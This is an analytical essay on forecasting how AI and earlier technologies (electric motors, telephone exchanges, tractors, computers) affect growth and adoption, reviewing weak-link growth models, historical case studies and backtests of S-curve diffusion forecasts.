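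The second half of the paper adds research to the model. Higher output pays for more research, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and output rises again. Jones and Tonetti simulate this loop under two calibrations. The figures below come from version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March 2026 and marked preliminary.

In the first calibration, AI continues the historical pattern of the whole private business sector. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under steady growth, equivalent to about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. It makes no visible difference for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or permanently leave 3% to people.

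In the second calibration, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that growth keeps accelerating until the model breaks down. The simulation also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about double the average US rate of the last 150 years. It is better read as a thought experiment about a different economy than as a forecast for the present one.

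Growth in the fast case is 13% in Jones's May slides, up from just under 10% in the March paper. The slow case barely changed, rising from 2.5% to 2.6%.

The two futures differ so much because their feedback loops differ in strength, which Jones and Tonetti summarise in one number, Φ. Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. Φ is 2.06 in the computer calibration and 0.95 in the historical one. The historical value is close enough to 1 that growth would eventually reach 19% a year, after a very long transition. By their approximate formula, an automation rate of about 1.75% a year, instead of the 1.7% they measured, would raise the historical Φ above 1. This century would look almost the same either way, so the modest figure for 2075 still holds. But the measurements are much too rough to show whether growth would eventually explode under the historical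 pattern.

### When one failed step spoils the product

The same idea applies within a firm or a single job. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because one of its rubber seals, called O-rings, became brittle in record cold and leaked, although the shuttle's other parts worked. In a 1993 model partly inspired by the accident, the economist Michael Kremer made a product's value depend on the qualities of all its steps multiplied together. If each of ten steps goes right 99% of the time, the product is sound about 90% of the time. If one step goes right only half the time, the product is sound at most half the time, even if the other nine are perfect. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* illustrates the idea with a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

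Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. If a worker spends two hours on each of four tasks and quality is proportional to time, giving one task to a machine leaves 2 hours 40 minutes for each of the other three, and their combined quality rises by a factor of 2.4. The machine is then worth using even if it does its task less than half as well as the worker did. So firms can have a reason to adopt mediocre AI early in O-ring jobs, provided that its mistakes lower the product's quality without ruining it.

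Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise while automation is partial, because the tasks left to people become more valuable. They also conclude that indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task separately, will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

### Why automation may arrive in lumps

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), Demirer, Horton and colleagues consider the order in which people do tasks. A data scientist might define a question, fetch the data, analyse them, draft a report and present it. If AI only drafts the report, a person has to check the draft. If AI also fetches and analyses the data, the person can still check only the final draft. Checking takes the same effort whether AI does one step or three, although a longer chain is more likely to contain a mistake.

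Suppose that each of three consecutive steps takes a worker 30 minutes, and that checking AI's output takes 30 minutes however many steps it did. If the output is wrong, the worker has AI redo the work and checks it again. AI saves no time on a single step, since checking takes as long as doing the work. For all three steps, the average time is 30/q³ minutes, where q is the chance that AI gets any one step right. This is less than the 90 minutes of manual work once q passes 69%. A firm would therefore not use AI that was right 60% of the time, but would give it all three steps at 70%. The average time saved is about 2.5 minutes at 70% and 49 minutes at 90%.

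Steady progress in AI can suddenly change how a firm uses it, after a long period in which nothing seems to happen. National adoption could still follow a smooth S-curve if firms have different thresholds, just as farms of different sizes adopted the reaper at different times.

Demirer and colleagues tested the theory on records of which work tasks people give to Anthropic's AI. The tasks that AI performs tend to be next to one another in a workflow. AI is also more likely to perform a step when it performs the neighbouring ones, even among similar steps in different workflows. It performs fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps are scattered. These findings support the idea of chains, but they cover only one period and do not test the prediction that would matter most to a forecaster, that use jumps when reliability crosses a threshold.

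### Can AI remove its own bottlenecks?

One objection to weak-link models is that AI may learn to do the scarce tasks too. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a confused dementia patient through the night. A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor replies that by about 2030, general-purpose robots will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. Human labour would then stop being the weak link, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks would no longer matter. The author expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

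This is mostly a disagreement about capability. The author accepts the model's structure but says it would produce fast growth with different assumptions about robots. The author is right that data ending between 2017 and 2023 contain little trace of recent AI. But the case for 2030 relies on extending trends in cognitive tests to physical work and on two papers about robot dexterity, which is thin support for such a precise date. The author also expects energy to limit growth once labour does not, so this account still includes a weak link.

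Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticizes the structure of Jones and Tonetti's model. The model assumes that new ideas improve machines at all tasks by the same proportion, but real inventors have good reason to work on bottlenecks, because they can earn the most there. The model also treats AI research like any other research, which leaves out AI that improves itself, and it assumes that AI will not change how productive research is. Coey suggests adding a stock of digital workers, which could grow much faster than the human population.

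The point about inventors is good, but inventors had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century, and the historical calibration already includes whatever they achieved. In the model's equations, digital workers would be another kind of capital, and they would relieve a bottleneck only if they could do the task in question. Coey's case for faster growth therefore depends mainly on AI making research more productive, and he supports that with anecdotes rather than measurements.

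Firms may also redesign a process so that it no longer needs the scarce task. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks and allow only new ways of doing them. Their example is tilling soil, first by hand, then with an ox and later with a tractor. But some farmers now plant without tilling, and the model cannot represent a task that disappears. A list restricted to tasks that existed both in 1950 and today leaves out such tasks, so it probably understates how flexible production is over several decades.

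In other models, bottlenecks delay explosive growth without preventing it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years, and adding bottlenecks does not change the result if automation advances fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) finds that growth can explode even though the share of tasks left to people shrinks very slowly in the long run, so the persistence of human tasks does not by itself guarantee slow growth.

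Related work on AI research alone also finds that progress could either speed up or slow down. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calculates that AI progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation if historical returns to research held and no other bottleneck emerged. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows that progress could slow if AI gets much better at the tasks it already does but the share that only people can do shrinks too slowly, because people then become the limit. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that a vast number of AI researchers would help only to the extent that they could divide the work and usefully recombine the results.

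Models that predict explosive growth differ from those that predict gradual growth mainly in how fast they assume the last human tasks will be automated. Nobody has measured that speed for AI, and the historical average is a poor guide to it because machines presumably took over the easier tasks first. This may explain why experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will progress, as Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

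### Output without dates of adoption

These models forecast output, which may barely grow even when AI deployment is enormous. In the software example, machines do an unlimited amount of work, but GDP rises by only 2%. Weak growth is therefore poor evidence that people are not using AI, and a forecast of rapid adoption does not imply an economic boom.

The models also give little help in forecasting when a particular technology will come into use. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task as soon as a machine is cheaper, without waiting for a permit, an insurer or a new depot. Yet their historical data include such waits, because they asked Deep Research how many producers had actually automated each task. The model therefore attributes every delay to machines that were not yet productive enough. Jones's slides offer self-driving cars as an example of gradual change, more than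 20 years after driverless cars raced in a 2005 contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. If a city had kept safe, cheap self-driving cars off its streets for five of those years, the model would treat the delay as slow technical progress. A forecaster could not use it to estimate how much sooner the cars would have arrived under a different law.

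## Electric motors, telephone exchanges, tractors and computers

Historians can sometimes distinguish delays caused by waiting for a better machine from delays with other causes, because old records show both what a technology could do and when people started using it. Supporters of the complement view cite electric power most often, largely because of the economist Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) and a longer essay, *Computer and Dynamo*, he compared computers with dynamos, or electric generators. Both were general-purpose technologies, meaning people used them across many sectors, kept improving them and built further inventions on them. Rapid technical progress in both at first brought disappointingly little growth in measured productivity.

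### Why early electric factories gained little

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power to the machines. As Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires*, all the shafts and belts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Turning the shafts took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required.

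Factory owners at first replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one electric motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500, through pulleys and shafts as before. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but nothing had changed on the factory floor.

During the 1890s some owners went further and gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. Workers could stop one department without stopping the others, and a factory typically burned 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel for power was about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so burning less coal saved less than 1% of total costs.

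The large gains came when owners put a motor on every machine and took the shafts down. They could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, which reduced carrying. Overhead cranes could move through space that belts had filled, and a firm could extend a building without rehanging its shafts. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. These figures came from enthusiasts speaking at engineering meetings, so they are probably higher than an average factory could expect.

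Giving each machine its own motor required five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving machines in groups. It also required machine tools with room for a motor, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models. Factories also needed a supply of current. In 1909 they generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 they bought the power for 57% of it from utilities. Few owners wanted to scrap a working steam plant. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its old shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

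The table uses Devine's figures for US manufacturing, with both productivity series rescaled to 100 in 1899.

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machines | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Between 1909 and 1919 the motors' share more than doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12%. Over the next decade the share rose by about the same number of percentage points, and output per hour rose by 72%. This fits the view that motors did little for productivity until factories had changed around them. But the evidence is circumstantial, because nobody counted how many factories had a motor on each machine. Devine infers from engineering debates, machine tool design and the growth of the utilities that the change came in the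 1920s. Much else changed in that decade too, and estimates by David and later economic historians attribute between a quarter and a half of its growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity to electrification.

Evidence from individual factories arrived only recently because the census records for those years no longer exist. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, instead used North Carolina's own reports on 714 cotton mills, where the share using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Damron compared each mill before and after it adopted electricity, allowing for changes that affected all mills in a given year, and found that output per worker rose by about 10%. Extra machinery and power explained little of this increase, and electrified mills did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth. He therefore concludes that most of the gain came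 from rearranging the work.

Damron also found that mills running entirely on electricity produced about 10% more per worker than mills without it, while mills that combined it with steam or water had no significant advantage. We would expect this from Devine's account. But this second comparison is between different mills rather than the same mill at different times, and Damron could not observe how the mills had arranged their machines. He attributes the remaining difference to rearrangement after ruling out the alternatives he could measure.

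His evidence on which factories adopted electricity is more direct. In other industries, factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity than those more than 70 km away. Of the 136 cotton mills that opened after 1919, only 19 lacked it. Three of those had moved into existing factories, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (Gaggl, Gray and colleagues, 2021) also uses geography to help show that power lines caused change rather than just followed it. It isolates the part of the grid's growth that depended on a county's potential for hydroelectric power. The average expansion of high-voltage lines between 1910 and 1940 raised the share of factory operatives and similar workers in a county by 3.3 percentage points and lowered the share of farmers by 2.1 points.

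Electrification therefore waited for complements, chiefly the grid and the redesigned factory, but also for the technology itself to improve. The best motors could not easily change speed, and current from power stations became cheap only with large steam turbines, which were not the main type of generator until about 1917. Since unit cost counts as capability here, a careful forecast based only on capability would have predicted some of the delay.

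### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone exchange in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and converted its last manual exchange in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) studies AT&T because the usual explanations for slow adoption don't apply to it. The company had plenty of capital, knew the technology well and made its own equipment.

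AT&T had also built its business around operators. Besides connecting calls, they timed them, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. To do without them, AT&T needed new telephones, new directories, mechanics to maintain the switches, and sometimes new buildings. It also needed regulators' approval to change its prices. Callers in large cities gave the operator the name of an exchange followed by four digits, but they couldn't dial a name on a dial that had only numbers. AT&T therefore printed letters beside the numbers so that callers could dial the start of the name.

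Feigenbaum and Gross represent this with a model of a firm with several activities, each of which involves its own task and a task shared by all of them, such as connecting calls. Automating the shared task saves α/2 per activity, but the firm loses β for each activity whose own task is still done by people. If β is greater than α/2, automating the shared task alone never pays, even if the machine is free, so the firm must either convert its other tasks as well or stay as it is.

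The model is plausible, but the dates give it less support than the ninety-year total suggests. When AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s, it found no material savings and no improvement in service. The equipment took about another decade to match operators on speed and accuracy. In 1917 AT&T recommended it for large cities, and two years later the first dial telephones were working. Most of the first 28 years was therefore a wait for capability, at least in the exchanges that mattered to AT&T. (A few small independent companies bought Strowger's switches early for rural exchanges, where it was hard to staff a switchboard all night.)

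Over the next sixty years, adoption depended more on the size of towns. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. The cost of connecting calls by hand therefore grew much faster than the number of customers, and automation saved far more in a large city than in a small one. By 1940, AT&T and other companies had at least partly converted 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked from 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. David's threshold model predicts this pattern, with towns in place of farms.

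Feigenbaum and Gross show that conversion changed the workforce. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half, while the numbers of clerks and mechanics grew. This shows that reorganisation accompanied automation, but not that the need to reorganise delayed it. Their evidence for the delay comes from company records, which are good evidence that the obstacles were real but don't reliably show how many years of delay each one caused.

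American regulation is unlikely to be the main reason AT&T, a regulated monopoly, was slow to convert its exchanges. State-owned services took from 1912 to 1976 to convert theirs in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. A lack of competition, however, could have slowed all three.

### Tractors and the case against obstacles

Tractors are the hardest case for the complement view. The number of horses and mules on American farms took forty years to fall from more than 26 million in 1920 to about 3 million. Yet a typical tractor cost about the same in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, when farmers bought many more of them. Earlier researchers had concluded that farmers were too slow to adopt tractors, and some blamed obstacles such as scarce credit.

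Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that the delay needs no such explanation. Their model assumes that farmers can rent tractors, horses, land and labour for a year at a time and always choose the most profitable combination. They first estimated the quality of tractors from the prices and features of almost every model sold between 1919 and 1955. By this measure, average quality more than doubled, so a farmer in the 1950s got a much better machine for a similar price. They then estimated how easily tractors could replace horses, and chose the remaining parameters so that the model matched the numbers of tractors and horses, relative to farm output, in 1910 and 1960. When they put in the actual prices, wages and interest rates for the years between, the model produced an S-curve very close to the real one.

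Wages mattered because farming with horses took more labour than farming with tractors. While labour was cheap, a farmer lost little by keeping horses. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled during the 1940s. If wages are held at their 1910 level, the model gives about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s, and the shortfall is much larger if tractor quality is held at its 1910 level instead.

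This is a strong result because it shows that an S-curve can appear without any obstacle to adoption, but it doesn't show that tractors faced no obstacles. Manuelli and Seshadri fitted the model to both ends of the period and adjusted farm productivity every year so that total output matched the actual figures. They also averaged prices and wages over five years, which they acknowledge partly stands in for the adjustment costs they left out. And the model uses wages that nobody could have known in advance. A forecaster in 1920 who predicted tractor quality perfectly would still have needed to foresee the Depression and the rise in wages during the Second World War.

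Gross (2016), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, criticises the assumption that every tractor of a given year had the same quality everywhere. Early tractors such as the Fordson, which Ford introduced in 1917, could plough and help to harvest wheat. But they sat too low to pass between rows of growing corn without destroying it, so a corn farmer who bought one still needed horses, whatever it cost. International Harvester solved the problem in 1925 with the Farmall, which had high clearance and adjustable wheels.

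Gross tested this on about 1,000 Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with a tractor rose by 0.4 percentage points more for each extra percentage point of farmland planted with wheat, but the increase did not vary with the share planted with corn. In the 1930s the pattern reversed. The result held when he allowed for farm size, credit conditions, New Deal spending and the price and number of horses. Census records from 1940 are consistent with it, showing many tractors built before 1930 in wheat counties and mostly recent ones in corn counties. He estimates that the Midwest would have had about 26% more tractors by 1930 if they had spread as fast in corn regions as in wheat regions.

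Early tractors were unsuitable for corn, a clear example of a technical limitation that capped adoption. A single curve fitted to national tractor sales in the 1920s would have combined a wheat market nearing saturation with a corn market that had barely opened. A forecaster who knew what tractors could not yet do could have avoided that mistake without a separate variable for credit or farmers' attitudes. Credit also looks like a weak explanation for slow adoption, because around 1930 about 80% of Midwestern farms had a car but only 25% had a tractor.

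International Harvester's executives voted in 1921 to stop paying for the Farmall's development, but the company's president overruled them. Gross argues that firms have too little reason to make a machine more general, because much of the benefit goes to other firms, such as the makers of attachments. This can delay capability itself, and a forecast that treats capability as a trend would miss the delay.

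### Computers and the productivity J-curve

By the late 1980s American firms had spent heavily on computers for years, but little gain had appeared in the national productivity figures. Economists call this the Solow paradox, after Robert Solow, who pointed it out. David argued that firms were still fitting computers into their old ways of working, much as factories had first used electric motors to turn their existing shafts.

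The best-known test of that answer in firms is a 2002 study by Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt. If computers and reorganisation are complements, a firm that has both should gain more than the sum of the gains from each alone. They found this pattern in firm-level data, and Feigenbaum and Gross cite the study as evidence that using computers productively involves changing the organisation as well as the equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross also cite later work that found something similar for predictive analytics, whose benefits depended on a firm's other computing investment, an educated workforce and its production strategy. In such comparisons, well-managed firms may both buy more computers and organise themselves better. Damron could partly address this problem by following the same mills over time.

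Reorganisation can also distort the productivity figures. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm buys new software, and ten of the workers spend two years redesigning how the firm uses it. Output falls to 90 units a year, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten workers are producing a better way of working, but statisticians don't count that as output. In the third year they return to their old jobs and the firm makes 120 units. Measured productivity jumps by a third, although the firm is only 20% more productive than at the start. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) call this dip and recovery the *productivity J-curve*.

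The J-curve is a good reason not to conclude from weak productivity growth that a technology has failed, but it is a poor basis for predicting success. Productivity would fall by the same 10% if the ten workers were redesigning the firm badly. A forecaster could distinguish a good redesign from a bad one only by measuring it directly, for instance by checking whether the first departments to finish had become more productive. As in the weak-link models, poor output figures do not necessarily mean that a technology is little used, since the firm in the example uses its software throughout the dip.

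The complement view produced a prediction about computers. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) saw signs of a coming phase of faster productivity growth. They deserve only a little credit for this, because US productivity growth had already picked up in the mid-1990s, and it slowed again after about 2004. David deserves more credit for his original comparison, which he made several years before the upturn. But nobody could have used the comparison alone to predict which year the upturn would start or how long it would last.

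### How long adoption usually takes

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, gives the broadest estimate of adoption lags, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over almost two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology about 45 years after its invention, but the lags varied widely and were shorter for newer technologies.

This measures the time from invention until a technology arrives in a country. A forecaster of deployment also needs to know how long the technology then takes to spread, which economists often measure as the time it takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its eventual level. Manuelli and Seshadri collect several such figures. One study of 21 innovations found an average of 15 years, and another study of 265 innovations found that most took between 15 and 30. Hybrid corn took 4 to 12 years, depending on the area. Diesel locomotives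 took 25 years and steam locomotives 54.

The two kinds of lag can differ greatly for the same technology. AT&T introduced its first dial telephones 30 years after Strowger's invention and made its last conversion 59 years later. So a 45-year average lag since invention is a poor guide to a technology already on sale in most countries, as chatbots were within months.

Evidence that adoption lags have shortened supports the expectation that AI will spread quickly, but part of such a trend can come from which technologies are studied. If inventions had always taken anywhere from 10 to 80 years to spread, a researcher in 2000 who studied only those already in wide use would find lags of up to 80 years among the inventions of 1900, but none longer than 20 years among those of 1980. The slower inventions of 1980 would not be in the sample yet. The trend is probably partly real, since news and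 goods travel faster than they did in 1900. Still, an adoption lag taken from a list of successes is the time a technology takes to spread if it succeeds.

### Selection and hindsight

The technologies that economists study in detail spread slowly even compared with other successful technologies. A logistic curve fitted to the figures for 1909 and 1929 implies that electric motors would take about 37 years to go from 10% to 90% of drive capacity. The same calculation for AT&T's dial telephones, which reached 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, gives 38 years. Both are well above the usual range of 15 to 30 years. Economists probably wrote about these technologies because they were puzzlingly slow, and then found complements that explained the slowness. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century without large changes in medical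 practice, so explaining their adoption doesn't require a theory of complements.

Technologies that stalled rarely appear in these comparisons either. Nuclear power grew from less than 4% of US electricity in 1971 to about 20% by 1990, then stopped gaining share. An observer in the 1980s who expected it to reach 78%, as electric motors did, would have been wrong. Manuelli and Seshadri attribute the rise to expensive oil, and the halt to cheaper oil and the cost of storing waste. Others would name safety rules or public opposition, and the growth figures alone cannot show which explanation is right.

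The choice of comparison can therefore decide the forecast. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disputes over whether artificial general intelligence would transform society are mostly about the history of technology, and only secondarily about the systems themselves. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling. The pattern was real, but he applied it to human thought, for which coal was the wrong comparison, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

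Some people identified the right complement for electric motors in advance. The engineer H. C. Spaulding called for separately driven groups of machines in 1891. By 1904 most observers expected nearly all large machine tools to have their own motors, and one engineer was demanding a complete redesign of the tools to suit them. Another, G. S. Dunn, was "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. He was right about the outcome, but individual motors did not become the usual method until after the First World War. The tractor's missing feature was also identified early. A writer said in 1922, three years before the Farmall went on sale, that corn farmers needed a machine that could cultivate as well as plough.

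The telephone forecasts were worse. In 1940, when AT&T had converted 60% of its system, hearings in Congress raised the prospect that the whole service would be mechanised "in a few years", but it took another 38 years. In 1964, well-informed observers made the opposite mistake. According to *telephone switchboard operators rise and fall* (2020), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, they thought the fall in the number of operators during the 1950s had been a temporary, one-time shift.

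A simple S-curve would have done better than either. Extending the logistic curve through AT&T's figures for 1930 and 1940 gives 99% in 1976, two years before the last exchange closed. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so choosing 99% makes the forecast look slightly better than it was. The method also works for electric motors if the forecaster starts late enough. A curve through the shares for 1909 and 1919 gives 79% for 1929, when the actual share was 78%. But a curve through the shares for 1899 and 1909, taking the earlier share as 5%, gives 68% for 1919, when the actual share was 53%. As with the Bass model, the early data contained too little information about later adoption.

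These two technologies are a weak test of S-curves in general, because there are only two and we know both succeeded. They do suggest that complements were least useful for predicting adoption once it was well under way. In 1919 the plain curve was enough to predict how many motors factories would have ten years later. It did not predict that output per hour, which had risen by 12% in the previous decade, would rise by 72% in the next. An engineer who knew how many factories still had shafts on the ceiling would have had some reason to expect that increase.

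## How forecasts with and without complements have scored

Electric motors and dial telephones were too easy a test of the plain S-curve. A backtest is more informative if it covers many technologies and the forecasts don't benefit from hindsight. Researchers have run large backtests of plain S-curves, but backtests of models with complements are much rarer. Apparently nobody has yet scored plain curves, complement-based models and capability-only forecasts on the same set of technologies.

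### A fair test

In a fair test, each forecaster uses only data that existed on the forecast date. Manuelli and Seshadri's tractor model would fail because it used the wages that farm workers later earned. The forecaster must also choose the complements before seeing the outcome, and forecast them too. If sales of electric cars in 2030 depend on the number of chargers in 2030, the forecaster has to predict both. A forecaster who uses only capability must likewise predict performance and cost.

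All three competitors then forecast the same quantity for the same dates. A convenient measure of error is the absolute log error, |ln(forecast/actual)|, which is 0.69 for a forecast of twice the true figure and also for a forecast of half of it. Let E be a model's median error across all the technologies in the test, and E_S the median error of the plain S-curve. The model's skill score is the share of the plain curve's error that it saves:

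skill = 1 − E/E_S

If the plain curve's error is 0.8 and the complement-based model's is 0.6, the model has a skill of 25%. A skill of zero means the extra variables did not improve the forecast, and a negative skill means they made it worse.

### Why the plain curve is hard to beat

A plain S-curve has no variable for permits, prices or trained installers, but its slope reflects their effect so far. Suppose a shortage of installers halves the rate of adoption from the start. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve will estimate a slope of 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the forecast will be right as long as the shortage lasts, even if the forecaster doesn't know about it. A model with a separate variable for installers would take more work and give the same forecast. It can do better only if the shortage eases or worsens and the forecaster predicts the change.

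*Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables* (Bass, Krishnan and Jain, 1994) explains how a model that ignores price and advertising can still fit adoption data well. The paper multiplies the adoption rate by x(t), which depends on the percentage rates at which price and advertising change. If price falls and advertising grows by constant percentages each year, x is constant. With x = 1.2, a Bass curve with p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 becomes one with p = 0.012 and q = 0.48. A forecaster who ignored price and advertising would estimate the second pair and fit the data just as well. A model without complements can therefore fit well even when complements matter, as long as they have changed steadily. Including them is most likely to improve a forecast when one is about to change course, for instance when a new law takes effect on a known date.

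Capability has the same difficulty, since technical progress is often steady too. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, compared how fast 18 products spread in the United States with how fast their underlying technologies improved. The products included household appliances, cars and medical imaging equipment. Products whose technologies improved faster also spread faster, although the relationship weakened in the later stages of diffusion. Improvement did not slow when diffusion did, so they attribute the slower diffusion to saturated markets.

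Woo and Magee's data also suggest when knowledge of capability might help a forecaster. The clothes dryer and the videotape recorder each took about 19 years from launch to reach 10% of US households. The dryer then needed another 18 years to reach 50%, while the recorder needed five. A forecaster who knew only their average speed up to 10% would have expected the two to keep spreading at similar rates. If the recorder's technology was improving faster, as the general pattern would suggest, that would have been useful to know. But Woo and Magee measured an association among products that all passed 50%, and did not test whether knowing the rate of improvement would have made forecasts more accurate.

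### How accurate plain curves are

The largest backtest so far is by Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*. It covers 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones. They compared several curves, including the logistic and a more flexible one, the Bertalanffy–Richards curve:

dY/dt = kY(1 − (Y/L)^β)

Y is the amount of the technology in use, L is its ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. Setting β to 1 gives the logistic curve. They used 2/3, which makes growth peak slightly before use reaches half the ceiling. Growth on a third curve, the Gompertz, peaks earlier still, at about 37% of the ceiling.

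The table uses results from the doctoral thesis behind the paper, Wagenvoort (2026), *A brief exploration of S-curves*. The log errors have been converted into factors, so an entry of 2 means the median forecast was either twice or half the true figure. Each entry is an average over all the later stages of adoption.

| Adoption at the time of the forecast, as a share of the ceiling | Bertalanffy–Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
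|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Wagenvoort and colleagues' forecasts from the 5% stage were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5, and by 2.8 for the moment when adoption reached half its ceiling. Their forecasts from the 10% stage were typically wrong by a factor of about two. Wagenvoort and colleagues overstate this accuracy when they describe their forecasts as typically within a factor of two even from the 5% stage. They treat a log error of 1 as an error of 100%, but it corresponds to a factor of 2.7.

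The skill score depends on which curve is used as the baseline. At the 25% stage, the Gompertz curve's log error was 40% smaller than the logistic's (0.38 against 0.63), so a forecaster who used the logistic as the baseline could report a skill of 40% for a model with no complements. The baseline curve therefore needs to be fixed in advance, as the complements do. Low average error is also a poor reason to prefer the Gompertz, because its forecasts at the 5% stage were typically only about half the true value.

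These figures probably overstate how well plain curves forecast in general. The researchers chose the value of β after looking at the complete histories. They also began with 1,362 series and kept only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling, so the test excludes products that sold well for three years and then disappeared. A curve fitted to such a product's early sales would have predicted growth, while someone who knew that the product lacked an essential complement might have predicted the failure. The backtest can't measure how often that happens.

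### Early forecasts and the ceiling

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, showed that early estimates of the adoption ceiling are systematically too low. They simulated adoption that followed the Bass model exactly, apart from random noise, then fitted the model to the early part. Under realistic conditions, this could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. In data for twelve real innovations, a 10% increase in observed adoption was associated with a roughly 5% higher estimated ceiling. A forecaster who refitted the curve every year would keep raising the estimate, and could easily conclude that obstacles were disappearing when only the amount of data had changed. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* later found that the estimates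 drift in opposite directions depending on how skewed the adoption curve is, which complicates any correction.

Wagenvoort found a larger bias at an earlier stage. In his simulations of logistic growth, the median estimate of the ceiling was 0.4 times its true value when adoption was at 5%. The typical forecast followed the true path up to about 20% of the ceiling, then flattened while adoption kept rising. The bias lasted until adoption reached 30% to 40%. He developed a correction that removed most of the bias when the data were not too noisy. Even so, a quarter of the corrected estimates were below 0.6 times the true ceiling, and another quarter were above 1.25 times.

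A forecaster who knows the ceiling from the law has the most to gain at this stage, but extra variables don't necessarily help. When Van den Bulte and Lilien gave the model more free parameters for six of the innovations, the estimates drifted more as new data arrived. With only ten annual observations, each additional parameter makes it easier to fit noise. In *Technological forecasting* (1998), Meade and Islam counted 29 models that the literature recommended and compared them by fit and stability. Their *Modelling and forecasting the diffusion of innovation* (2006) reviews 25 years of research.

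Early forecasts can miss the timing of adoption by years even when the ceiling is known. Wagenvoort gave his model each technology's ceiling, estimated from its complete history, and had it forecast when adoption would reach half that level. With data up to 2.5% of the ceiling, which was enough for a forecast for 56 technologies, the median forecast was eight years late. With data up to 10%, which was enough for 86 technologies, it was less than two years late. The model's 90% ranges were also too narrow. With data up to 10%, they contained the true year for only 45% of the technologies, or 76% after he widened them.

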